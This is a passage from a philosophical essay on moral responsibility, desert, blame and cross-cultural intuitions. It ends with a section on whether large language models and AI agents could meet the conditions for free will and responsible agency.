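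Waller accepts that people make free choices and improve themselves. Alfred Mele described Betty, a six-year-old who decides that her fear of the basement is babyish and gets rid of it by going down there repeatedly. She intentionally changes herself, and she doesn't need an infinite series of earlier choices to do it. Mele thought we should reject any idea of responsibility that required such a series. Waller accepts Mele's account of how freedom develops, but adds a twin brother, Benji, who is slightly less confident and decides to wait until he grows out of the fear. Betty's success makes her bolder, while Benji learns to doubt himself, and twenty years later she is campaigning against the racism that he puts up with. Both act freely, and Waller is willing to say that Betty is morally better, but he denies that she deserves credit or that Benji deserves blame.

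The story plausibly explains how small differences can grow, but the argument depends on a strong principle of fairness. Waller seems to assume that we may treat people differently only for differences they ultimately controlled. But a driving examiner can fairly pass some candidates and fail others, even though some had better eyesight or more patient teachers, provided everyone had a good enough chance to learn. Waller could answer that failing a test is less serious than deserving to suffer, and that the test exists to keep roads safe. This is reasonable, but it means that whether unequal treatment is unfair depends on the kind of treatment and its purpose.

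The comparison may also matter less than it seems to. If Karen had kept quiet too, we could blame both women equally, and neither could complain that we had treated the other better. To show that they still wouldn't deserve blame, Waller has to rely on the claim that people can't deserve blame for characters they didn't ultimately make, which is essentially Galen Strawson's step 2.

Pereboom also accepts that people can have the abilities but denies that this makes them deserve blame, as the case of Plum showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that most sceptics deny only the responsibility that would justify desert-based responses such as resentment and indignation. They would rule out retributive punishment, including the death penalty, but courts could still impose sanctions to restrain offenders, rehabilitate them or deter others.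 So sceptics can use nearly everything that naturalists have discovered about the ability. For instance, a court that wants to rehabilitate an offender needs to know whether the offender can respond to reasons.

### Fair opportunity

One defence of desert, from Brink and Nelkin, starts from a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. They hold that being blameworthy means deserving censure and sanction, and that how much someone deserves depends on both wrongdoing and responsibility.

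Brink and Nelkin trace the idea partly to Hart, who thought the criminal law should respect people's power to shape their future by informed choices. This explains why it is unfair to convict people under a law passed after they acted. It also explains why crimes of *strict liability* are so troubling. They don't require any fault, so someone can do everything in their power to obey the law and still be guilty.

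Brink and Nelkin agree that people have a fair opportunity only if they could have done otherwise. They mean that the person has the general ability to do otherwise and that nothing relevant impairs it at the time. The porter could meet this condition even if determinism is true.

The examples clearly show when punishment would be unfair, but it is less clear that they show when anyone deserves it. Suppose the hotel gives proper notice of a rule against humming and fines a porter who hums. The porter had a fair opportunity to avoid the fine, but the rule is silly and the fine does no good. Brink and Nelkin distinguish two kinds of *retributivism*. On the negative kind, culpable wrongdoing is necessary for punishment but doesn't justify it on its own. On the positive kind, culpable wrongdoing gives us at least some reason to punish, though mercy might outweigh that reason. Fair opportunity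 supports the negative kind well. But having no complaint about unfairness isn't the same as deserving to suffer, so the positive kind needs a further argument.

Hieronymi argues that a fair sanction requires an opportunity to avoid it because sanctions usually exist to influence people's choices, so a sanction that nobody could avoid would burden people for no purpose. But having a choice isn't always enough to make a sanction fair. Suppose an instructor sets an essay at short notice in a week when a student has important family events. The student could skip the events and finish on time, but a late penalty might still be unfair because avoiding it would require too great a sacrifice. Whether an opportunity is adequate therefore depends on what we can reasonably expect of people, and libertarian free will wouldn't settle that.

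This supports Brink and Nelkin against Waller, because Louise may have had an adequate opportunity to object even if Karen's was better. But on Hieronymi's explanation, opportunity matters because of the purpose of sanctions, and basic desert was supposed to be independent of that purpose.

### Desert within a useful practice

Another defence accepts that blame needs a purpose but assigns that purpose to the practice as a whole, as Vargas does. For example, an instructor may introduce late penalties to get essays in on time, but consider only who was late when applying them. Hieronymi points out that a system of sanctions is fair only if people enforce it uniformly, so enforcement depends on what each person did, even though the system exists for its future benefits. The porter could then deserve blame for keeping the wallet much as the weightlifter deserves the medal.

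On this account, there is a real sense in which the porter deserves blame, and it doesn't require anyone to have created their own character. The obvious drawback is that this isn't basic desert. If the practice of blaming did no good, the porter would deserve no blame, however badly they had behaved.

A penalty may be fair even if the person doesn't deserve it. A conscientious student might plan ahead and set a reliable alarm, but oversleep through bad luck. In a large class, checking such stories might take too much time, invade students' privacy and reward good liars. Hieronymi thinks it may then be fair to penalize even this student. But few people would say the student deserved it.

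A defender could reply that blaming the student, unlike giving a late penalty, implies that the student was at fault. A good practice of blame would therefore excuse the oversleeper, even if the marking system couldn't. This seems right, but it means that blame has to be accurate as well as useful. The ability helps with accuracy because it means the porter could have done better, but it doesn't make the porter deserve to suffer.

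It is hard to say how much would change if we settled for desert of this kind. Hieronymi, who opposes basic desert, thinks giving it up would require less change than Pereboom supposes.

### Revealing the agent and answering for the act

Gary Watson suggested in 1996 that responsibility has two "faces". An act is *attributable* to someone when it expresses what they value. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy explains that, on Watson's view, people are *accountable* for an act when it is fair to sanction them for it. If the porter kept the wallet out of greed, the theft reveals something about the porter, whether or not punishment would be fair.

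The distinction came out of Watson's debate with Susan Wolf about people whose terrible childhoods formed their values. Wolf thought merely attributing bad acts to such people was a superficial assessment. Watson disagreed, because we learn something important about people from acts that express their basic values. But holding people to account also involves making demands of them and treating them badly if they don't comply, which raises questions of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson allowed that we should perhaps blame people less if squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult for them to learn to respect our standards.

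Attributability is the part of responsibility that most resembles strength. A theft can reveal greed, just as a lift reveals how strong the lifter is. Galen Strawson's regress argument may not apply to this kind of responsibility, since it doesn't require people to have chosen their values. Psychologists can also investigate whether an act came from someone's values or from something like a seizure.

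The drawback is that the most disputed part of blame belongs to accountability. The theft may justify the guest in thinking that the porter is greedy and in keeping a closer eye on their luggage, but it doesn't by itself justify a fine. A fine requires accountability, which has to be supported by an argument about fairness or about the purpose of the practice.

It is harder to tell whether resentment depends on basic desert, because philosophers disagree about what resentment implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three recent accounts. Peter Graham holds that resenting someone involves thinking that they violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Twedt Strabbing holds that it involves thinking that they showed too little good will and could have shown more. Gideon Rosen holds that it includes the thought that they deserve to suffer for what they did. If Graham or Strabbing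 is right, the guest's resentment may be accurate even if nobody has basic desert. But if Rosen is right and nobody deserves to suffer, all resentment is mistaken.

Many people stop resenting a thief who returns the money and sincerely apologises, which suggests they never wanted the thief to suffer. However, they might not believe an apology from someone who didn't feel at all bad about the theft.

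## The objection that responsibility is only preference

A guest who resents the porter for keeping a wallet seems to be making a claim about the porter, but some philosophers think the guest is mainly expressing a preference. If so, psychologists could describe everything the porter is able to do without finding any responsibility, because they would need to study the guest instead.

People who say that responsibility is "only preference" may mean at least three things:

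- Calling someone responsible expresses an attitude and states no fact, much as booing does.
- It states a fact, but only about what the speaker, or the speaker's culture, happens to want.
- The ability to act on moral reasons is real, but our interests decide which ability counts and how much of it is enough.

The claim about interests is the hardest to answer because it is partly true. Even the trainer who tested the weightlifter had to choose the trials and the pass mark.

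### Blame as an expression of attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson helped develop *emotivism*, the view that moral sentences serve mainly to express feelings and to influence other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Suppose two managers argue about whether to blame Marek for reading a guest's letters. They may disagree in belief about whether he knew the letters were private. If they come to agree on every such fact but only one of them still wants to blame him, they disagree in attitude. Stevenson thought that moral disputes nearly always involve both kinds, but that the disagreement in attitude is what makes them moral. The argument ends once the managers feel the same way about Marek, even if some of the facts remain in doubt.

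In *Ethical Judgments and Avoidability*, Stevenson (1938) used this approach to explain why we blame people only for what they could have avoided. For him, an act was avoidable if a different choice would have prevented it. Like Schlick, he treated blame as a way of influencing what people do, so it can work only on acts that depend on their choices. This explanation doesn't require a special fact about desert.

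Much of the naturalist's view survives this objection. Whether the porter could have avoided the theft, in Stevenson's sense, is a fact about the porter. Stevenson also thought that moral words have descriptive as well as emotive meaning, so "the porter is responsible" might both state that the porter had a certain ability and express a readiness to blame. Such an emotivist can accept that the ability exists and is natural, and deny only that "so the porter is to blame" adds a further fact.

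In *The Non-Reality of Free Will* (1990), Richard Double argued that our ideas about responsibility and free choice conflict with one another, so nothing could satisfy them all. He concluded that when we call people free or responsible, we express attitudes and say nothing true or false. An obituary in Leiter Reports (2021) identifies his distinctive contribution as the argument that if subjectivism is right about ethics in general, none of the familiar theories of moral responsibility can be true. According to Metapsychology's review of one of his later books, *Metaethical Subjectivism*, Double later distinguished subjectivism, which is a claim about whether objective values exist, from claims about what moral sentences mean. The distinction is useful because people might be trying to state facts about responsibility and failing every time.

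A conflict within a concept doesn't show that people who use the concept are only expressing attitudes. Physics changed our idea of solidity, but nobody concluded that people who called a table solid had only been expressing an attitude towards it.

Emotivism also has trouble with sentences that mention responsibility without ascribing it to anyone. Suppose a hotel manager says, "If the porter wasn't responsible, we owe the porter an apology." If it turns out that the porter wasn't responsible, it follows that the hotel owes an apology. This inference is easy to explain if "the porter wasn't responsible" can be true, but harder to explain if those words only express a feeling, because the manager needn't have that feeling when making the conditional statement. The philosopher Peter Geach made this objection in the 1960s. Later expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have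 offered answers, but philosophers still disagree about how well those answers work.

Even if one of these answers succeeds, expressivism is much more plausible about blameworthiness than about responsible agency. "Marek notices more of the guests' reasons than Tove does" is true or false regardless of how anyone feels about the two of them.

### What a speaker or a culture wants

If "the porter is responsible" just means "I want to blame the porter", it can be true or false, so it can be used after "if" without difficulty. But then people could hardly ever be wrong about who is responsible. Suppose a guest blames the porter for a theft and then learns from the hotel's camera that a burglar did it. The guest will say, "I was wrong about the porter." But if the guest had only been reporting a wish to blame the porter, the report was correct when it was made, and only the wish has changed since.

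Appealing to a culture's preferences instead of an individual's doesn't help the objection. Courts in early modern Europe tried women for raising storms by witchcraft. If being responsible just meant being someone the culture wants to blame, those courts would have been right about who was responsible for the storms.

In *Relative Justice*, Tamler Sommers defends *metascepticism*, the view that no theory of moral responsibility is objectively correct. Despite the book's title, he is not a relativist, because he doesn't think each culture's standards are correct for that culture. He notes that philosophers defend their theories by appealing to intuitions, and argues that intuitions about responsibility differ too much between cultures to support any one theory.

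Most of the examples come from *honour cultures*, in which people have few resources, little protection from the state and good reason to fear theft. In some of them, a murder victim's family may kill any member of the murderer's clan. In others, families kill women who were raped for having had sex outside marriage. So these cultures seem to blame people for acts they didn't commit, or for things they neither intended nor controlled.

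Sommers argues against the reply that such judgments come from ignorance or prejudice and that well-informed people everywhere would eventually agree. He points out that people in these cultures have often criticised and debated their own norms without giving them up. He also takes psychological work on how people acquire norms to suggest that different social conditions will keep producing different norms. For example, a reputation for revenge is more useful where there are no police.

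Cogley's (2012) review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Tamler Sommers. Relative Justice*, gives better replies. Sommers condemns honour killings, so someone who believes in universal standards of responsibility can ask Sommers to set aside intuitions that depend on mistaken moral norms. It may also be useful to treat people as responsible without believing that they are, as modern courts do under strict liability. In one Icelandic saga, Sam tortures Hrafnkel, who later kills Sam's brother, and the judges refuse to prosecute. They may have accepted the killing as a way of punishing Sam, without thinking that his brother was responsible for the torture. Cogley adds that Hrafnkel didn't kill a stranger, and that cultures generally seem to care whether a person had some control over an outcome or some close connection to it.

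The replies work well for the saga but less well for the honour killings, where the family's anger does seem to be aimed at the woman herself. Here we have to say that the family are wrong about her, and Sommers would ask what makes them wrong.

### Asking people in many countries

Striking examples such as sagas and honour codes don't show how much ordinary people's judgments vary. For *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues asked 322 people in ten societies about stories of wrongdoing. Eight were small-scale societies that lived by hunting and gathering, herding or growing food, and the other two were in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. The stories described acts such as stealing, hitting someone and poisoning a water supply, and the researchers varied whether the act was intentional.

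Intentions and mitigating circumstances affected people's judgments in every society, but the effect was large in Los Angeles and small on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Hadza participants in Tanzania and Himba participants in Namibia judged poisoning the water very harshly whether or not it was an accident.

This is good evidence that the usual Western view of accidents isn't universal, but weaker evidence that responsibility is only preference. Where a village depends on one source of water, carelessness with poison may itself be a serious wrong. In parts of the Pacific, people consider it improper to speculate about what someone else is thinking, so they may give intentions little weight because they doubt that anyone can know them. People who disagree about how much intentions matter can still agree that meaning to take someone's bag differs from picking it up by mistake, and that difference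 is a psychological fact in both Fiji and Los Angeles.

In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages about wrongdoers who couldn't have done otherwise or weren't the ultimate source of what they did. Overall, people tended to hold these wrongdoers responsible anyway. Participants in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East blamed someone more if they were the source of the act, but this mattered less to Asian participants. In all regions, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were more likely to think that determinism rules out free will.

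The wording of the question may affect people's answers more than the country they live in. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia a more abstract question, whether anybody could be fully morally responsible in a deterministic universe. Most students in each place said no. So people in very different places seem to blame a particular wrongdoer whose act was determined, but doubt in the abstract that determined people are responsible. This agreement doesn't prove that either tendency is correct, but we would expect more variation between places if intuitions about responsibility were only local tastes.

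Emilsson (2024), in *Minimal Optimism*, defends a view that fits this mixture of agreement and disagreement. On this view, our most general needs and circumstances are enough to make *some* concept of responsibility unavoidable for creatures like us, but they don't commit us to any particular version of it.

### A 12-year-old on two sides of a border

Lena is 12 and has stolen a phone. The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales and 14 in Germany, so a court in England could convict her but a court in Germany couldn't. She would have the same mind in both countries but a different legal status. This seems to strongly support the view that our interests decide who is responsible.

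The laws suggest that more than preference is involved. A German court can convict someone aged 14 to 17 only if they were mature enough to see that the act was wrong and to act on that insight, which is very close to requiring receptivity and reactivity. Until 1998, English law presumed that children aged 10 to 13 didn't know their act was seriously wrong, and the prosecution had to prove otherwise. So lawmakers in both countries have tried to take account of an ability that develops gradually, and earlier in some children than in others.

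A fixed age limit is bound to get some children wrong. Let *p* be the proportion of children of a given age who have enough of the ability. Let *w* be how many times worse it is to punish a child who lacks it than to exempt a child who has it. If the law holds the whole age group responsible, it makes a mistake about a proportion 1 − *p*, and each of these mistakes counts *w* times. If it exempts the group, it makes a mistake about a proportion *p*, and each counts once. Holding the group responsible therefore does less harm when (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than *p*, or in other words when:

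*p* > *w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

The proportions in this table are invented:

| Age | Have enough of the ability | *w* = 0.5 (more than 33% needed) | *w* = 4 (more than 80% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | Exempt | Exempt |
| 10 | 35% | Responsible | Exempt |
| 12 | 60% | Responsible | Exempt |
| 14 | 85% | Responsible | Responsible |

Two governments could agree on every figure in the second column and still set the limit at 10 in one country and 14 in the other, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If we read this as *w* = 10, more than 91% of an age group must have the ability for the limit to be set at that age, and even 14 is too young.

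This value of *w* is a moral choice that no study of children could reveal. But the 60% would be a finding, once we had said how much of the ability is "enough". Lena's understanding and self-control are also facts about her under either law. The age limit concerns when the state may punish children, not whether they can be to blame. German and English parents who found the phone in Lena's bag would presumably both make her give it back and apologise.

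### The firefighters' test

People choose the pass marks for tests of physical ability, but we don't conclude that the abilities are unreal. Many North American fire departments use a test in which candidates wear a 50-pound (23 kg) vest and have 10 minutes and 20 seconds to complete eight tasks, such as climbing stairs, pulling a hose and dragging a dummy. Suppose Ana takes 10 minutes and 35 seconds. She fails, though a department that allowed 11 minutes would have passed her. Somebody chose the limit, but how long Ana took and whether she met the limit are both matters of fact.

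Some limits are also better than others. If a department allowed 40 minutes, it would hire people who couldn't get anyone out of a burning building. We can't choose any limit we like, because how fast a fire spreads doesn't depend on our interest in rescuing people. Similarly, a country that set the age of criminal responsibility at three would punish children who couldn't understand the law.

The comparison is less helpful in other ways. Ana takes the test herself, but both countries' laws use Lena's age as a stand-in for her ability instead of testing her, which is more like hiring firefighters by height. Nearly everyone also agrees about what firefighters are for, whereas people disagree about whether criminal law should mainly protect the public, reform offenders or give them what they deserve. Until they agree on that, they can't check whether an age limit serves its purpose.

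The choice of *ability* is also more controversial. Firefighters clearly need to be able to pull a hose, but it is less clear whether a responsible agent needs only to know what is wrong, or must also be able to resist temptation or feel what an act means to its victim. A 16-year-old might pass a test of reasoning but fail a test of restraint. Someone has to decide which test to use, and that decision is partly moral.

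Finally, Ana wants to pass because passing gets her a job, whereas a defendant who "passes" a test of responsibility may go to prison. Ana can reasonably accept a slightly arbitrary limit for the sake of a clear rule, but a limit that exposes someone to punishment needs a justification that also considers that person's interests.

Our interests help determine who counts as responsible, but it doesn't follow that they alone determine it. Someone who says that Lena is responsible relies on facts about what she can understand and control, and on a standard that other people can criticise.

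### What merits anger

We can also accept that responsibility depends on us, without reducing it to preference, by saying that it is *response-dependent*. A thing has a response-dependent property because it calls for a certain human response. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, argues that being blameworthy is like being funny. Puns, pratfalls, silly walks and savage satires are all funny, but it is hard to find anything they have in common except that they amuse us and deserve our amusement.

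Shoemaker then considers things that make us angry. A workman tosses heavy slates off a roof without looking and just misses you. A man in a cinema laughs whenever a woman in the film is beaten. An employee does everything you ask, but with obvious condescension. Philosophers usually say that people are to blame for something bad if they brought it about voluntarily, knowingly and under their own control. But the workman didn't know he was endangering anyone, and the man in the cinema probably didn't choose to find the scene amusing.

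In studies with David Faraci, Shoemaker also found that people blame wrongdoers who never had a chance to learn better. In one story, a brutal dictator had brought up his son to admire cruelty. Participants rated the son's blameworthiness at about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 6 for someone much like the father. Shoemaker concludes that no set of prior conditions explains all our judgments. On the alternative view, someone is blameworthy for an act if, and *because*, they merit anger for it.

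Meriting anger is different from attracting it. Suppose that everyone at the hotel dislikes one porter's loud voice, while a charming colleague steals from the guests and makes them laugh. The loud porter attracts the anger, and the charming one merits it. Shoemaker gives several reasons for making this distinction:

1. When we explain why someone is to blame, we mention what they did. We say "you broke your promise", not "most people would be angry with you".
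2. We think that even a very common reaction can be mistaken. A comedian whom millions find funny may not *be* funny, and a community that resented people with severe intellectual disabilities would be wrong about them.
3. If the blameworthy were whatever typically angers people in standard conditions, we would need to say which conditions are standard, and nobody seems to know.

A reaction can also be merited when there is good reason not to have it. A joke at a funeral may be funny even though nobody ought to laugh, and a thief may merit anger even if the victim would be happier without it.

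This improves on saying that responsibility is whatever we prefer, because preferences don't usually need to be merited. If I like vanilla ice cream and you don't, neither of us is mistaken, but someone who gets angry with the loud porter is.

### Whether the anger or the fact comes first

Brink and Nelkin hold the rival view that people merit anger because they are blameworthy. The porter was able to do better and didn't, which made the porter blameworthy, and the guest's anger was appropriate for that reason. Both sides can accept that people are blameworthy if and only if they merit anger, but they disagree about which explains the other.

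One way to approach the dispute is to ask whether anger is more like amusement or fear. There is a good case that fear responds to danger, and a bear is dangerous whether or not anyone fears it. Shoemaker thinks amusement doesn't respond to a property that exists independently of it in this way. Every attempt to define what is funny, for example as a harmless surprise, seems to include things that aren't funny, such as an unexpected guitar riff.

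Anger seems to be in between, but closer to fear. The workman, the man in the cinema and the employee all show too little regard for other people, which is what Strawson thought resentment responded to. Shoemaker accepts that poor regard for others can make anger fitting in a particular case, but argues that it is a reason for anger only because humans are built to respond to it angrily.

Shoemaker also has a case that regard doesn't seem to explain. Two equally careless drivers are texting as they pass your house. Your dog runs out in front of the second car and is killed. Many people would blame the second driver more, though the drivers' attitudes were the same. The obvious reply is that it is natural to be *angrier* with the second driver, but that both are equally to blame. Shoemaker warns that anyone who denies that luck affects blame will have to blame people for all the bad things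 they would have done in other circumstances. That would follow if we denied that any kind of luck affects blame, but it isn't clear that it follows if we say only that careless drivers are no more to blame when a dog happens to run out.

Carty (2025) discusses a different objection, by Shawn Wang, in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*. In Wang's example, Henry and Heru each steal from Ann, and Heru is very slightly less able than Henry to recognise and act on moral reasons. Heru therefore seems slightly less responsible. Wang argues that human emotions are too coarse for Ann to be slightly less angry with Heru, so responsibility can't depend on emotions. Carty replies that emotions vary more finely than Wang thinks, and gives Strawson's example of parents, whose attitudes change by small steps as a child grows up.

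Shoemaker could also say that Ann's actual anger doesn't matter, because the theory concerns the anger that each thief *merits*. But then we need to explain why Heru merits slightly less anger, and the obvious explanation, which Brink and Nelkin would give, is that Heru's ability is slightly weaker.

### Two readings of Strawson

Philosophers often credit Strawson with the idea that holding people responsible comes before being responsible. Patrick Todd has argued that this idea is either harmless or absurd, a dilemma Beglin (2018) sets out in *Responsibility, Libertarians, and the “Facts as We Know Them”*. If Strawson meant that people are responsible when it is *appropriate* to hold them responsible, then a libertarian, who thinks that responsibility requires a freedom incompatible with determinism, can agree and add that it is appropriate only for people who have that freedom. If he meant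 that people are responsible when we *in fact* hold them responsible, then babies would become responsible if we all started resenting them.

Beglin accepts that no plausible version of Strawson's idea strictly rules out libertarianism, but thinks the idea can still give some reason to doubt it. On Beglin's reading, the matter is settled by why we hold people responsible, not merely by what we do. If a restaurant kitchen is organised to produce food efficiently but its cooks keep getting in one another's way, we can criticise it by the standard of its own purpose. Our practices of blame likewise express a basic human concern about how other people regard us. Resenting babies would be a mistake because it wouldn't serve that concern.

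This deals with the babies, and it explains how a whole community can be wrong. But the comparison with the kitchen is imperfect, because a restaurant's owner can say what the kitchen is for and can change it, while nobody chose our basic concerns. Beglin follows Strawson in thinking that we couldn't give them up. A critic may accept all this and still say that responsibility is a matter of preference, though a very deep one that everyone shares. But a preference that we can't give up, and that allows us to be right or wrong about particular people, doesn't support the conclusion that anyone may call anybody responsible.

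Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, thinks Strawson's picture has a more surprising consequence, that what we may demand of people depends on what is ordinary among them. If everybody's memory and self-control gradually declined to the level of someone fairly drunk today, we wouldn't spend our lives making allowances for one another. We would stop expecting people to remember requests or hold back every outburst, and forgetting a request would no longer be disrespectful.

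Physical strength is only partly like Hieronymi's example. If everyone became weaker, hotels might start calling a porter "strong" for lifting 60 kg, but 60 kg would weigh what it does now. In her example, both the standard and the thing we are measuring change, because an outburst that used to be an insult no longer is one.

The same could happen with less innocent limitations. If most people became too bigoted to treat strangers decently, treating strangers badly might stop counting as disrespect. Hieronymi answers that we can criticise a society's standards by appealing to ideals, such as equality or avoiding pain. These ideals need only be the sort of thing that could be correct and that people can argue about; we don't have to prove that they are correct. Hieronymi suggests that the best defence of an ideal may be to display it vividly, which art perhaps does better than argument.

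This shows that someone who accepts Strawson's picture can criticise a society in which nearly everyone is bigoted. It won't satisfy someone who suspects that ideals are just preferences. Hieronymi would regard that as a general doubt about morality, which a theory of responsibility doesn't have to answer. That seems fair, but the naturalist then needs an argument from outside the theory to say why the bigots are wrong.

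Strawson later moved some way towards the rival view. According to *Taking the Straight Path* (De Mesel, 2022), he accepted a criticism by Rajendra Prasad and gave up one of his arguments that determinism is irrelevant to responsibility. He then listed conditions that a responsible person must meet, including the ability to do otherwise.

### Whether "merits" can be natural

Shoemaker's theory shows that blameworthiness is a natural property only if the word "merits" in it can be explained in natural terms. Shoemaker says that a thing merits anger if a properly working human sense of anger responds to it, and that a very sheltered or brutal upbringing can leave someone with a defective one. The naturalist therefore has to explain in natural terms what it means for a sense of anger to work properly.

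"Properly" can't mean "typically", because then meriting anger would again be the same as attracting it. It might refer to what anger evolved to do, just as a heart works properly when it pumps blood. Perhaps angry people got others to treat them better, and so had more descendants. But anger at outsiders, or at weaker people who refused to give way, may have been just as useful to our ancestors. Anger that was doing what it evolved to do might then be directed at people who had done nothing wrong.

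A more promising idea is that people merit the anger we would still feel if we knew all the facts, weren't tired or drunk, and reacted in the same way to similar cases. Psychologists could begin to investigate this, for instance by showing people the film from the hotel's camera and seeing whether their anger with the porter goes away. But Shoemaker admits that two people with equally refined sensibilities might still disagree about whether something merits anger, with no further fact to decide between them. In those cases, at least, Sommers would be right that no answer is objectively correct.

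The naturalist could say instead that anger represents its target as being a certain way and merits approval when that representation is accurate. Carty notes that Shoemaker's account of fitting anger can be read this way, although Shoemaker's later work suggests a different reading, on which anger has its own internal standards. If the guest's anger represents the porter as having shown too little regard for the guest, we can check much of that by finding out whether the porter knew whose wallet it was and was able to return it. But then the lack of regard comes before the anger, as Brink and Nelkin think, and the anger no longer explains why the porter is blameworthy.

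This also leaves "too little" unexplained. Suppose the porter returns the wallet but doesn't bother to look for a glove that the guest lost at the same time. The guest thinks a decent porter would have looked, and the porter thinks returning the wallet was enough. They may agree about everything the porter knew, wanted and could do, and still disagree about whether the guest has any reason to be angry.

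## Whether artificial agents have the ability

A forklift can lift a 100 kg trunk just as a porter can, though it uses a hydraulic pump instead of muscles. If responsible agency is an ability in the same sense, we can't rule out a machine because of what it is made of. Whether a machine has the ability depends on whether it can recognise moral reasons and act on them.

Most of the current argument is about *large language models* and the *agents* that developers build from them. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The agents can also use software tools, send messages or operate equipment.

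### Addition with rolling balls

In another post from June 2008, Yudkowsky used arithmetic to make the point about materials. Someone who can build an adding machine from electronic logic gates can also build one from Lego, ant trails or rolling ping-pong balls. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who understands addition will see that the balls are adding, even though the machine is deterministic, somebody designed it to add, and a sceptic might call the result "artificial addition".

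If a man outside a burning orphanage weighs his fear against his duty and then runs in or runs away, Yudkowsky holds him responsible for that decision, even if an alien built him. But Yudkowsky accepts that a mind wouldn't be responsible for a decision it played back like a tape recorder, without considering anything.

One of his readers objected that the balls don't really add, because their positions stand for numbers only by our convention. Philosophers call this kind of representation *derived intentionality*, where "intentionality" means being about something. The word "wallet" is about wallets only because English speakers use it that way, whereas the porter's thought about a wallet is about the wallet however anyone else interprets it.

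The objection has some force for arithmetic. Suppose one gate in the machine releases a ball only when two balls arrive. The gate computes "and" if a ball stands for 1 and no ball stands for 0, but it computes "or" if the values are swapped, and nothing in the gate determines which it is. Another reader imagined finding a strange machine that gives correct sums for a long time and then a wrong one. It may be a broken adder, or it may be a working machine that calculates something else that usually agrees with addition. We can't tell which without knowing what its maker intended.

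Other readers replied that we can't interpret just any object as an adder, so something about the machine itself must make the interpretation possible. One suggestion was that an interpretation counts only if it is much simpler than the machine, though people can disagree about how to measure simplicity.

There is a better reply for machines that do more than display results. Suppose the hotel buys a robot porter that finds lost wallets and returns them to their owners. However we relabel the robot's internal states, the wallets will still reach the right guests. Any explanation of this has to mention wallets and guests, but it needn't mention the guests' *needs*, because the robot might only be matching faces to photographs. So the adder example removes one bad reason for denying that machines have the ability, but it gives us no reason to think that any machine has it.

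### List's test

A machine might also meet the three conditions that List sets for free will in people. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, counts any system as having free will if it meets them:

1. *Intentional agency*: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities*: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

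A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, and a sleepwalker doesn't. To check whether a machine meets them, List asks whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour well. He takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sometimes wrote as if an agent were simply anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For List, such predictability is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself.

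To check for intentional agency, we look for internal states that function like beliefs and goals. A critic may say that language models can't have beliefs because they give different answers to different users. List replies that accurate beliefs would help a system with many of the tasks we give it, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. He mentions an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

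List thinks that when we explain a system's behaviour in terms of its goals, we assume that it had alternatives. If we ask why a self-driving car went through a junction rather than stopping, for example, we treat stopping as an option. List thinks the car can have this option even though its program is deterministic, because a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another.

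Causal control depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the robot porter returns a wallet because it has the goal of getting lost property to its owners. The goal made the difference if the robot would not have returned the wallet without that goal, and would still have returned it with the goal had the owner been on a different floor. Engineers can sometimes test this directly by changing the goal and seeing what happens.

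List thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. That is usually so with people, and List thinks it could also be so with an AI system too complex for us to explain in any other way. He sees no need to call a chess program or a thermostat free. We can describe the chess program as wanting to win and choosing the best move, but we can explain it equally well as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next.

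This standard seems to depend on who is explaining. A much better engineer might understand a language model without mentioning goals, and a much better neuroscientist might understand the porter without mentioning them either. List answers that the porter would still have returned the wallet if a few neurons had fired differently, but not if the porter had wanted to keep it. So even a complete description of the porter's neurons would be a poor guide to what we would have to change to get a different result.

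Others think the intentional-agency condition is too easy to meet. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie 2026) describes the *enactivist* view, which bases agency on how living things organise themselves. An enactivist agent maintains its own boundary, has standards that come from what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulates its interactions with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that current language models fail these conditions. But a bacterium seems to meet them, so they can't be enough to make the porter responsible, though they might be necessary.

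List doesn't claim that any existing system passes his test, but he reports that Frank Martela (2025) uses the same three conditions to argue that some agents built from language models already have "functional free will". List is sympathetic to the approach but dislikes the phrase. Martela contrasts functional with "physical" free will, which could suggest that machines have an inferior version, whereas List thinks free will is not a physical notion, even when applied to humans. Since they agree about the conditions, whether Martela is right depends mainly on what the agents do and how well we can explain their behavior without mentioning goals.

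List thinks that meeting his three conditions for free will isn't enough to make a system morally responsible, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly meet all three conditions, and we don't blame a chimpanzee for theft. An AI agent that books hotel rooms could likewise have goals, options and control over what it does without being able to recognise that cheating a guest is wrong.

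### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible at all:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality*, which means having states that are meaningful to the agent itself, and the capacity to treat one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
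4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and can't treat their actions as their own.
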